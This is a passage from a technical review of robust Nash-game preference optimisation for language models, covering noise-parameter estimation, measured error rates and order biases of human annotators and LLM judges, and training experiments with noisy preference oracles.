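To get round the difficulty, Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a price γ on departures from P-hat. Writing D for the sum of KL terms above, the payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π, μ) + β·KL(π′, μ) + γ·(D − ρ).

The game has four players. The leader chooses the policy π and a second player sets γ, both to raise the payoff. The follower chooses the opposing policy π′ and an adversary chooses the matrix P, both to lower it. All four update simultaneously by optimistic mirror descent.

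In this proxy game, γ must be chosen before the follower and the adversary respond, whereas in the original problem it can depend on the follower's policy. The proxy's value is therefore never above the true worst-case value, so any guarantee it gives is valid, though it may be too pessimistic.

The convergence proof requires the payoff to be jointly convex in the follower's and the adversary's choices. If the follower's policy changes by s and the matrix by t, the two penalties contribute at least βs²/2 + 2γt², while the product of the changes can subtract up to st. The total is never negative if βγ ≥ 1/4. The algorithm therefore keeps γ above a floor γ_min with β·γ_min ≥ 1/4, which can lower the proxy's value by up to ρ·γ_min.

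Ahmed and colleagues prove that the leader's average policy after T rounds is within order 1/√T + ρ·γ_min of the best worst-case value. The underlying rate is 1/T, but the proof restricts the matrix entries to stay away from 0 and 1, and balancing the error from that restriction against convergence speed gives 1/√T. The rate assumes exact gradients and a known P-hat, so it does not account for noise from individual votes.

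The bound's constants are very large. One of them contains e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. With ten equally likely responses and ρ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a solution to the proxy within 0.1 only after at least 67 million rounds. The bound also grows at least as fast as 1/ρ³ when ρ is small. Ahmed and colleagues note that the algorithm itself may be much faster than the bound suggests.

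### How loose the certificate can be

At β = 0.1, the floor γ_min must be at least 2.5. With ρ = 0.05, the theorem allows a gap of 0.125, which is large compared with typical preference margins. At β = 0.01 and the same ρ, it allows a gap of 1.25, which is more than the whole range of win rates. Keeping the gap below 0.01 at β = 0.1 requires ρ ≤ 0.004, which means every entry of the estimate must be within about 0.045 of its true value.

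The example with three tied responses shows that the loss can actually occur. With β = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and a uniform reference policy, the uniform policy has a worst-case value of about 0.485 in the regularised game, but the proxy gives a certified value of only 0.375.

According to the paper, the gap disappears if the best γ lies in the permitted range for every pair of policies. This condition cannot hold as stated. When both players use the reference policy, the win rate is 1/2 for any matrix, so the best γ is zero, which the floor on γ excludes. A weaker condition that applies only near the solution might be enough.

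### Estimating the noise parameters

Every one of these methods needs a number that ordinary preference data do not supply.

| Method | Errors allowed | Needed in advance | What remains with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip correction, robust DPO | flips at one rate | q | nothing, if q is right |
| R3M | a shrinking share of bad labels | λ | nothing, if Bradley-Terry holds |
| Trimmed likelihood | any change to a fraction f | f | a shortfall that depends on f |
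| Robust Nash Alignment | any matrix within ρ | ρ | the worst case, plus up to ρ·γ_min |

Votes alone cannot determine the flip rate q. A pair that splits 66–34 could reflect a true preference of 66% and no flips, or a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 0.3. Collecting more votes on the pair makes the 66% estimate more precise but does not distinguish between these cases. Votes do set an upper limit on q, because under uniform flips every observed win rate lies between q and 1 − q. If annotators agree 95% of the time on even one pair, q is at most 0.05.

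Developers can estimate the error rate q directly by giving annotators control questions with known answers. If annotators get 20 out of 200 wrong, the estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02. Developers tend to choose obvious questions as controls, so the estimate may be too low for close pairs, where errors matter most.

Repeating questions to the same person is another option. If people have fixed preferences and slip independently at rate q, the share a of repeated answers that match is q² + (1 − q)², which gives

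q = ½·(1 − √(2a − 1)).

A self-agreement rate of 82% corresponds to q = 0.1. However, undecided people also contradict themselves, and a person with a stable misconception never does.

Chowdhury and colleagues choose q by cross-validation. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. This is a sensible way to tune the loss, but it measures the noise poorly because the held-out labels also contain errors.

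Annotator-reliability models estimate a separate error rate for each person from how often annotators agree, without needing an answer key. If every question has one right answer and annotators err independently, two annotators with flip rates qᵢ and qⱼ agree with probability ½ + ½·(1 − 2qᵢ)(1 − 2qⱼ). For example, if annotators 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%, their flip rates must be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, provided that each is right more often than wrong.

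The model assumes that each comparison has one right answer. If two annotators share the majority view and a third consistently holds the minority view, the model therefore assigns the third a flip rate of 1, and the correction reverses every vote that person casts.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest setting ρ with concentration inequalities, so that the set contains every statistically plausible matrix, or leaving the choice to domain experts. Under the standard large-sample approximation, with ten responses and n votes on each of the 45 pairs, a 95% confidence region has a radius of about 31/n, so ρ is 0.31 at 100 votes per pair. An adversary who uses all of ρ on one evenly split pair can move that pair's entry by 0.37, whereas separate confidence intervals, wide enough for all 45 to hold at once, would allow errors of only about 0.16. Reducing ρ to 0.004 takes around 7,700 votes per pair, or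 nearly 350,000 in total.

This calculation covers only sampling error. Including a shared bias of 0.05 in every entry requires ρ to be at least 0.225, and the theorem's gap at β = 0.1 then exceeds one half.

### The price of protection when the oracle is sound

Flip correction does little harm when the labels are clean. Assuming q = 0.1 for an oracle that flips no labels makes β = 0.1 act like β = 0.08. Trimming does more harm, because the least likely votes in clean data reflect genuine disagreement. If the true preference on a single pair is 70% and the algorithm discards the least likely tenth of the votes, it removes only dissenting votes and estimates 78%.

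For Robust Nash Alignment without a KL penalty, the ordinary Nash policy of P-hat wins at least 1/2 − √(ρ/2) of the time in the worst case, and the robust policy does at least as well. Since the ambiguity set includes P-hat, the robust policy's exploitability is at most √(ρ/2) if P-hat is correct.

The actual loss in win rate can be much smaller. Suppose there are two responses, the estimate correctly gives response 1 a 55% win rate over response 2, and ρ = 0.05. The ordinary Nash policy always gives response 1. The robust policy gives it about 66% of the time, which raises the guaranteed win rate from 39% to 43%. Because the estimate is correct, this change lowers the policy's actual win rate against response 1 from 50% to 48.3%.

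Training with a radius much larger than the actual errors can reduce a policy's worst-case value. In small games, Ahmed and colleagues found that policies trained with ρ = 0.4 had a lower worst-case value on average than the non-robust policy when the actual errors stayed within a radius of 0.05 or 0.10.

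## Measurements of how human annotators and model judges err

The flip rate q, the share of corrupted votes and the radius ρ all have to be estimated from measurements of the people or models that vote. Researchers have measured how often annotators agree, how often a judge changes its verdict when nothing relevant has changed, and how often it picks the wrong answer to questions that have a right one. Most of this work concerns model judges, because asking a model thousands of questions is cheap.

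### How often people agree

The most widely used figures for human agreement come from MT-Bench (Zheng et al., 2023), a set of 80 two-turn questions with human votes on pairs of model answers. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that two MT-Bench voters agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as a vote, and 81% of the time on pairs that neither called a tie. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) cites a human agreement rate of 65.7% for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 open-ended instructions.

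We can't infer how many votes are wrong from an agreement rate alone, because mistakes and differences of opinion can produce the same figure. Agreement of 81% could result from mistakes that flip about 11% of votes on pairs with one better response, or from an 89–11 split of opinion on every pair with no mistakes.

Much of the disagreement between annotators goes beyond near-ties. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 response pairs, three to five annotators score both responses in each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts a pair as divergent if annotators favour different responses and at least one of them scores the two responses two or more points apart overall. By this definition, 24% of the pairs diverge.

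The remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. When a prompt is vague, annotators are in effect answering different questions, and a clearer prompt would bring them closer to agreement but wouldn't remove differences in taste. Repeating questions to the same people helps to separate taste from carelessness, but few datasets allow such checks. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), preference datasets that keep each annotator's separate votes are scarce. PRISM, a well-known dataset, assigns a single participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item.

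MultiPref has two votes from crowdworkers and two from screened experts on each of its 10,461 pairs. *Whose Gold?* concludes that the two groups disagree widely on individual pairs, but that this has little effect on the rankings when a benchmark compares only a few models. Training uses individual pairs, so the choice between crowdworkers and experts can change the preference matrix even if both groups would rank the finished models in the same order. The study compares different people at one time, so it doesn't measure how stable one annotator's answers are over weeks or months.

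### Model judges compared with votes and with known answers

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges in March and April 2026, ranging from GPT-4o to models released that spring. All ran at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, with built-in reasoning switched off. On MT-Bench, excluding pairs that people called a tie, the judges matched the human vote 79% to 85% of the time, about as often as people match each other.

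On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, the same judges scored between 65% and 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B are less than one point apart on MT-Bench and 29 points apart on JudgeBench. Mistakes and disagreement in MT-Bench's human votes explain much of the difference. If 11% of votes are mistakes or minority opinions, a judge that always picked the better or more popular response would match a single vote only 89% of the time, so it is hard to tell a good judge from a mediocre one.

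Comparing a judge's verdicts with known answers measures how often it errs, and repeating the questions tests whether those errors would average out. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same prompts twice to seven language-model judges, five of them released in 2026. On pairs from public preference datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol disagreed with the dataset's label 24% of the time but changed only 1.8% of its verdicts on the second run. About 96% of its disagreements must therefore have recurred, compared with 24% if its errors had been independent between runs. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labels may be wrong, but querying the same judge again would not identify them.

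A judge's consistency can itself introduce error into a preference game. If people split 60–40 on a pair of responses, a judge that always picks the more popular one gives it a preference probability of 1 instead of 0.6, an error of 0.4 in that entry of the preference matrix. When preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy depends on the relative sizes of the margins, which cannot be recovered from such a judge's choices.

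### Learned preference models

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, most of which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer. Given two responses, these models return a probability for each, as a learned preference model does. Their training data are not public and may include some of the test items, so their scores may be higher than they would be on unseen items.

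On the pairs from preference datasets, accuracy ranged from 65% to 78%. The mean squared error of the models' probabilities ranged from 0.17 to 0.28, and two of the eight models did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. It is hard to say how good 0.17 is, because if people split 80–20 on every pair, even a model that predicted the exact split would score 0.16 against single votes.

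All eight models were much more accurate, at 92% to 100%, on maths and science questions where one response was deliberately less clear than the other. But a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better response in an emotional tone. On the preference pairs, adding an invented citation to the better response lowered accuracy from 66% to 41%, and adding it to the worse one raised accuracy to 81%. The 2026 language-model judges reacted to tone and citations in much the same way. These figures probably overstate the bias, because the rewrites may have changed clarity as well as tone, and distrusting an invented citation is arguably reasonable.

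Judge errors can harm training even when they don't change the verdict. In tests of how tone, citations, order and claimed popularity affect model judges, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without reversing its verdict. An algorithm that uses the probability itself, as SPPO does with PairRM, includes the full shift in its training signal.

### Changed verdicts when the order is swapped

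Order bias has fallen sharply in the strongest judges. Lukassen and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdict changed when the two responses were swapped, then subtracted how often it changed when the judge saw the same prompt twice. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for each of the five from 2026. It was larger in most of the typed decision models, reaching 24 points, even though some of them are built on one of the 2026 judges.

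Norman and colleagues found more variation among their 21 judges. Depending on the judge, a response's position shifted its chance of winning by an average of 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B). These averages can hide changes that cancel out. GPT-4o-mini's average shift on MT-Bench was only 0.047, but swapping the order of the responses changed 12.7% of its verdicts there and 38% on JudgeBench. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. In a smaller test with 29 questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the response shown first won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 72% of questions.

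The improvement may not extend to long arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes with the parties presented in both orders. Eight judge models showed significant order bias. Three, including Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning switched on, favoured the party presented first, and five favoured the second. Reversing the order also changed individual decisions more than a steady preference for one position could explain.

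Averaging over both presentation orders makes the preference matrix antisymmetric, but it removes only the part of the advantage from going first that both responses share. A swap test cannot measure the rest because it gives only two win rates for response y, one when y comes first and one when it comes second. There are three unknowns: the judge's underlying preference and the advantage each of the two responses gains from going first.

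*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of JudgeBench responses, showing each pair in both orders and checking the verdicts against reference answers. When swapping the order changed the verdict, the first verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the verdict stayed the same, it was right 60% to 69% of the time. Discarding every order-dependent verdict would therefore still leave 31% to 40% of these judges' remaining verdicts wrong.

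### How Xu and colleagues measured non-transitivity

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two judges that are now several generations old. For each AlpacaEval instruction, they took the answers of three models and had each judge compare every pair, twice in each order. They averaged the judge's probabilities over the four calls and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They counted an instruction as non-transitive if no ranking of the three answers, with ties allowed, could produce the three results.

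They repeated this for four sets of three models. The table gives the models' win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard and the share of instructions with non-transitive results, first with the tie rule and then without it.

| Win rates of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | Without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 25.6% | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
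| 29.7%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| 26.5%, 25.6%, 22.1% | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, non-transitivity was highest when all three models being compared were close in quality. When two models differ greatly in quality, small errors by the judge don't reverse its preference. When they are close, the order of the answers or a shift in the judge's criteria can reverse it, and one reversal among the three comparisons is enough to create a cycle. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern as judge, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it could hardly tell the answers apart. Swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three preferences on over 96% of instructions, and averaging over both orders then produced many ties.

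Most of the non-transitive cases come from the tie rule. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 54% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model can produce these rates, but under the rule they become two ties and a win, which counts as non-transitive. Without the tie rule, almost all the remaining cases are strict cycles, the kind that matter for a preference game. For the three closest models, GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 strict cycles in 805 instructions.

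### How far order bias explains the cycles

With the tie rule, the verdicts comparing the three closest models were non-transitive on 68 of the 805 instructions. Swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of the three verdicts on 588 instructions, and 67 of these were non-transitive, compared with only 1 of the 217 whose verdicts were stable. This strong association doesn't establish that order bias caused these results, because close pairs make both order-dependent verdicts and non-transitivity more likely.

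Two further results suggest that order bias is only part of the cause of non-transitivity. Averaging over both orders lowered GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with a single random order, with the smallest reduction for the three closest models. When Xu and colleagues asked the judge to reason before answering, it became less sensitive to order but also less transitive. The number of instructions with fully stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, while non-transitive results rose from 68 to 153.

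When Xu and colleagues averaged the results over all instructions, no cycles remained among 20 models. Averaging helps leaderboards but not training, where each prompt has its own preference matrix.

### Cycles in newer judges

Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure for Qwen2.5-Max, a model from 2025: 67.96% of responses belonged to a non-transitive group. This figure is not comparable with Xu and colleagues' percentages because it counts responses instead of instructions, compares more responses at once, and treats a pair as tied whenever the verdict changes with the order of the responses. A chain of such ties and one clear win can place many responses in the same group. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a third measure, the share of all groups of a given size that contain a violation.

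Judges trained on another judge's labels can inherit its non-transitive preferences. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts and tested it on responses from models that had not supplied training data. The non-transitive share was 64.28%, and it fell to 50.50% when they removed the verdicts that caused cycles before fine-tuning. Agreement with human votes rose by only 0.6 points, so most of the removed inconsistency had little to do with whether the judge agreed with people.

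Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random error around a single ranking could explain such results. That explanation, like Bradley-Terry, requires that if A is usually preferred to B and B to C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of those preferences. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items many times on each of four tasks. In nearly every case, the models violated this rule more than sampling error allows, and the violations remained significant when the wording and the order of the items were fixed.

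In two of the tasks, the models judged which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. These questions have one correct ranking, so the violations must be errors. On the other two tasks, about jokes and moral dilemmas, violations could also reflect several consistent points of view, and Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. A preference game can handle such a mixture just as it handles a divided population, but a judge's mixture is not guaranteed to resemble the preferences of the people who will use the trained model.

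Cycles and instability are separate faults in a model judge. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deciding which homeless households or emergency patients should come first. Llama's choices contained the fewest cycles within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. A judge that chose a new random ranking for each run would have no cycles within a run, but its rankings would be unstable between runs, so a developer has to check for both faults.

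### Errors that judges share

A panel of judges reduces error only if the judges fail on different pairs. *MindTailor* compared three model judges (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-4.5 Air) on responses meant to give emotional support. Any two agreed on 82% to 91% of the pairs that neither called a tie, compared with 81% between people. High agreement can come from accuracy or from shared mistakes. If two judges err independently and are each right 85% of the time, they would agree on about 75% of pairs. To agree on 91%, each would have to be right about 95% of the time. Without an answer key, we cannot tell whether accuracy or shared mistakes explain the agreement here.

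Lukassen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They estimated how strongly each prompt tends to make a judge change its verdict when irrelevant features change, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 between the typed decision models and the 2026 language-model judges. Individual verdicts overlap less, because the correlation is between prompt effects, but it suggests that the judges on a panel would change their verdicts on many of the same pairs. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges reduces the error variance to 62.5% of a single judge's, compared with 25% if the errors were independent, and even a very large panel cannot reduce it below 50%.

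Judges from different model families sometimes rank models differently. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude Sonnet models ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, although truncated answers affected some of these comparisons.

### Unequal flip rates and changes over time

Ayyagari also ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate between runs was 4.9% on Arena-Hard. Among the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight accounted for all the changes. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes, excluding tone and citations on the better response, reversed 30% of the verdicts that the typed decision models had given with less than 60% confidence,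 and 3% of those given with more than 90%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on how close the pair is.

Correcting every vote for one flip rate is therefore wrong for most pairs, though the resulting error may be small. Flipping 40% of the votes on a pair with a true margin of 0.02 changes its matrix entry by 0.016, while flipping 3% on a pair with a margin of 0.4 changes that pair's entry by 0.024. Some of the inconsistency may not be error, since an accurate oracle should give split votes on a pair that divides people evenly. Tone and citations in the better response are more dangerous because they reverse even confident verdicts.

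Flip rates between identical runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. These flips are variation around a fixed average, not drift. Long training runs face a different risk, because providers update and withdraw models. One older Gemini model disappeared from the platform while Ayyagari was preparing to test it. Replacing the judge partway through a run changes P-hat, so the policy starts moving towards a different equilibrium.

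### The assumptions of the proofs

| Assumption | Measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Errors have mean zero | 31–40% of order-stable verdicts wrong in *Will the Judge Flip?* | Fails for these judges; unknown for people on questions of taste |
| Errors are independent | Prompt effects correlate at 0.95 across two kinds of judge (Lukassen and colleagues) | Doubtful for panels of models |
| Antisymmetry | A swap changes 9% and 17% of the median judge's verdicts on two benchmarks (Norman and colleagues) | Fails, but averaging over both orders restores it |
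| One flip rate for all pairs | A rate of about 40% on wavering comparisons, 4.9% overall (Ayyagari) | Fails, mostly on close pairs |
| Stability over time | Flip rates of 0.13–9.7% between identical runs (Ayyagari) | Roughly holds for an unchanged judge over a short period |

The first row is the hardest to test on the prompts where preference games are most useful. A request for advice or a joke has no answer key, so the only standard is the average preference of the intended users. Detecting a bias of 0.05 on a single pair takes about 400 votes from a representative sample, because that brings the standard error down to 0.025. MultiPref has four votes per pair, so its standard error can be as high as 0.25. Pooling many pairs can reveal a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers, but a bias specific to one pair would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

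## Training experiments with noisy preference feedback

Small simulated games are the cleanest test of the convergence proofs because researchers choose the preferences themselves and can measure exactly how far a trained policy is from equilibrium. For a real prompt, nobody knows the true preference matrix, so we learn little by training a language model on unreliable votes and scoring it with the same votes. However, only some simulations include noisy feedback.

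### Reversed votes in control tasks

SPO, a self-play algorithm by Swamy and colleagues, rewards each attempt at a task with the share of recent attempts it beats. In their first test, three groups of voters each rank three options consistently, but the combined votes form a cycle. SPO found the Nash policy almost exactly across a range of group sizes, while a reward model trained on the same kind of votes always led to a single option.

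A second test used a simulated walking robot on a flat surface. An attempt loses to any attempt that ends in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the attempt that ends further from the centre wins. By symmetry, the Nash policy spreads its end points evenly over the slices. During training the robot's end point moved round in full circles, so the average over the run appeared to match this even spread. But if each checkpoint favours one slice, a robot trained to finish one slice ahead would beat it. The votes in this test contained no errors, so vote errors did not cause the circling, which Liu and colleagues also found with exact win rates.

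Swamy and colleagues tested noisy votes on control tasks with a known reward, reversing each vote with a fixed probability. They scored the policies by the true reward, averaged over ten random seeds. SPO matched the reward-model method on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. They had expected this because a reward model averages out errors across all the votes it has seen, while SPO uses each vote directly.

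SPO compares each attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 earlier ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, the reversals add an error with a calculated standard deviation of 0.13 to a win rate based on 10 comparisons, and 0.04 to one based on 100. They also shrink the real differences between attempts to 60% of their size. The ranking of attempts stays correct on average, so in theory learning should be slower but move towards the same policy, and the results are consistent with that. The test doesn't show whether noise does more harm when preferences are cyclic, because each task has a true reward.

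Learned oracles have a different weakness. When Swamy and colleagues stopped updating the reward model partway through training, the policies consistently got worse. We would expect this from the sample bounds for learned preference models, because the policy moves away from the data used to fit the model.

### Step sizes in the EGPO simulations

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO, which updates the policy twice per round, on random preference matrices with ten responses. With exact win rates, its duality gap fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as their theorem predicts. At β = 0.1 they used a step size of 0.1, about twice the maximum the theorem allows, so that limit appears conservative.

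Two other results from the exact runs affect how we should interpret the noisy runs. Nash-MD levelled off at a positive distance from equilibrium, as Munos and colleagues had predicted for a fixed step size, so a plateau does not prove that the oracle is noisy. Ordinary mirror descent did about as well as EGPO when β was large, which fits the last-policy bound by Liu and colleagues.

In the sampled version of the tabular test, Zhou and colleagues estimated each update from 100 samples, with β = 0.01, and cut the step size to 0.0002, a hundredth of its value in the exact run at the same β. If every sample uses single votes, the error in each estimated win rate is roughly calculated to be about 0.15 near equilibrium. With that error, the published noise floor is 31 nats, while the floor from the reweighted inequality, which shrinks with the step size, is 0.012 nats.

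We can't determine which floor describes the algorithm better from a run at one step size, but we could with a second run that uses the same number of samples and a step size of 0.002. The reweighted bound allows the final distance to grow tenfold, while the published bound gives no reason to expect any change. Small steps also have a drawback, because at 0.0002 the bound on the starting distance takes 500,000 updates to shrink by a factor of e.

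### When a network has to handle many prompts

EGPO's advantage did not carry over to a harder game. Tiapkin and colleagues created a game in which every prompt is a random matrix that determines the preferences, and one network has to learn a good policy for all prompts. No reward function fits these preferences. They compared their method, Nash Prox, with EGPO, Nash-MD, Online IPO and Online DPO over 25 random seeds.

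Nash Prox, with a second penalty ten times as strong as β, reached the lowest exploitability. Online DPO diverged, which is unsurprising for a method that assumes a reward. EGPO's double update did not stabilise training. Zhou and colleagues had also tried EGPO with a small network, but that network only had to learn one policy, without prompts.

The exploitability of every rival method both rose and fell during training. Tiapkin and colleagues say this demonstrates that their stability condition on β is necessary, but noise in the sampled updates or too large a step can also make exploitability rise for a while, and a method can converge without improving at every step. The main comparison varies the algorithm and keeps the oracle the same, so it can't show how much of the instability comes from noisy votes.

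### Robust training in small cyclic games

Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the preference matrix itself. They generated 60 prompts with three responses each. The preferences among each set of responses form a cycle, with one slim margin of 0.015 to 0.04 and two large margins of 0.25 to 0.4. With margins in the middle of these ranges and no KL penalty, the Nash policy gives the responses probabilities of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. Reversing the slim margin moves all the probability to one response.

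Both methods received the same matrix and β was 0.05. The ordinary method solved the game as given, and the robust one prepared for any matrix within radius ρ. When an adversary then chose the worst matrix within the same radius, the robust policy did better on all 60 prompts:

| Radius ρ | Average gain in worst-case value | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 96% |
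| 0.4 | 0.049 | 97% |

These gains are modest, and training with too large a radius can make a policy perform worse than the ordinary one. This already happened at a training radius of ρ = 0.2 when the adversary's radius was 0.05.

The errors in this test were also larger than the description suggests. Ahmed and colleagues call the two large margins untouchable, because turning a win into an equally large loss would exceed the adversary's budget. But erasing a margin takes a much smaller budget, from 0.14 for a margin of 0.25 to 0.51 for a margin of 0.4. By this calculation, an adversary with ρ = 0.2 can overturn a large majority on about a quarter of the prompts, and one with ρ = 0.4 on about four fifths. The gains therefore don't come only from protecting slim majorities.

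The experiment did not test the convergence theorem for the four-player game, because it used a method that solves the adversary's problem exactly. At ρ = 0.2, that method came within 0.0014 of the best possible value. For the same β and ρ, the theorem guarantees only that the four-player method comes within 1 of the best value, which is the entire range of win rates.

### Reranking with three groups of annotators

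The next test by Ahmed and colleagues used 8,000 opening sentences from film reviews, each with eight continuations written by a small language model. Scoring rules simulated three groups of annotators, who favoured detailed, concise or balanced writing. The training matrix averaged the three groups' preferences. For evaluation, the researchers altered this matrix in 600 ways per prompt and counted how many of the altered versions gave the robust policy a win rate of at least 50% against the ordinary one.

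At β = 0.01, the robust policy passed this test for 77% to 99% of the altered matrices. The main text describes these matrices as new mixtures of the three groups, while the appendix describes them as random changes to the matrix. However, separate results for new mixtures are similar, at 78% to 97%.

These percentages are the share of altered matrices under which the robust policy beats or ties the ordinary policy, not win rates over responses. A robust policy that won 50.1% of comparisons under every altered matrix would score 100%, and so would an exact copy of the ordinary policy, because it would always tie.

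The test may also measure a lead that the robust policy already had under the training matrix, rather than its robustness. The win rate between two fixed policies is a linear function of the matrix, so random changes that are roughly symmetric around the training matrix raise it about as often as they lower it. If two different policies tied exactly under the training matrix, each would come out ahead in about half of the altered ones. A score far above 50% therefore suggests that the robust policy already beat the ordinary one under the training matrix, which is possible because the KL penalty keeps the ordinary policy from being unbeatable. The score also fell as the changes got larger, from 98.6% to 84.4% at the smallest training radius in the main results, as we would expect if random changes gradually outweighed a small initial lead. Reporting the win rate under the original matrix would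 show whether the robust policy had this lead.

### Summaries judged by outside models

Ahmed and colleagues trained two small language models on Reddit posts from the TL;DR summarisation dataset, with β = 0.005, and compared the robust method with Nash-MD. The training preferences came from PairRM or from a Bradley-Terry reward model that was right on 72% of validation pairs. Three larger models that were not used in training then chose between the two methods' summaries of 1,000 posts. The table shows how often they preferred the robust policy.

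| Trained model | Training oracle | ρ | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Gemma-4 31B | Nemotron-3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | PairRM | 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | PairRM | 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Bradley-Terry | 0.01 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Bradley-Terry | 0.05 | 57.4% | 59.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 0.01 | 54.2% | 51.8% | 46.2% |
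| Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 0.05 | 64.0% | 72.0% | 58.3% |

With PairRM, the judges preferred the robust policy in five of six configurations, and the sixth was a tie. Across the full table, the robust policy has 13 clear wins, four ties and one loss, given a margin of error of about three points. This is good evidence that the robust method produces summaries that other models prefer. But the margin of error covers only the choice of posts, not the variation between training runs.

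Protection against oracle error may not explain the wins. The robust method also trains a separate opponent, whereas Nash-MD uses a blend of the current and reference policies as the opponent. A run with the separate opponent but no adversary would distinguish the two effects. The training radius, ρ, also has no consistent effect. With PairRM, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased Nemotron's preference for the robust policy by 24 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 8. With the Bradley-Terry oracle and the same trained model, the same change in ρ lowered Nemotron's preference and increased DeepSeek's.

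Length might explain part of the result. In three of the printed examples, the robust policy's summaries are 41, 41 and 40 words long, while the Nash-MD summaries are 27, 36 and 33. Some judges praised the longer summary for its context, and others preferred the shorter one for being concise. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern, but a length-controlled comparison would be easy to run.

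The chosen radii are also too small to cover the judges. PairRM's log-odds on these summaries are typically about 3, or about 95% confidence. A judge that gave firm answers and contradicted PairRM on 5% of such pairs would be at an average distance of 0.20, four times the larger radius. The worst-case guarantee would then not apply, even if training had solved the robust game exactly. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verify the guarantees.

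### Nash Prox with a separate judge

Tiapkin and colleagues also used Nash Prox to train a 4-billion-parameter Gemma language model on votes from a 2-billion-parameter judge. They used a separate 27-billion-parameter Gemma model for evaluation. Nash Prox won 94% of comparisons against the model before preference training, 56% against Online IPO and 53% against Online DPO. The margins of error were below two percentage points at 99.9% confidence.

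The comparison with Online IPO helps show the effect of the second penalty, which is the main difference between the methods. The penalty may help by stabilising training, or by keeping the policy away from responses that the small judge overrates. Repeating the comparison with judges of different accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, since a worse judge should increase the benefit only under the second.

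Online DPO diverged in the synthetic game, but here it beat Online IPO 53% to 47%, possibly because preferences on ordinary prompts contain few strong cycles. In the summarisation experiment, only 1.4% of the triples that PairRM compared were cyclic. An algorithm's rank in strongly cyclic games may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on language models. Tiapkin and colleagues left out EGPO and Nash-MD, which they estimated would take about a thousand GPU-hours per configuration.

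### When the training oracle is also the judge

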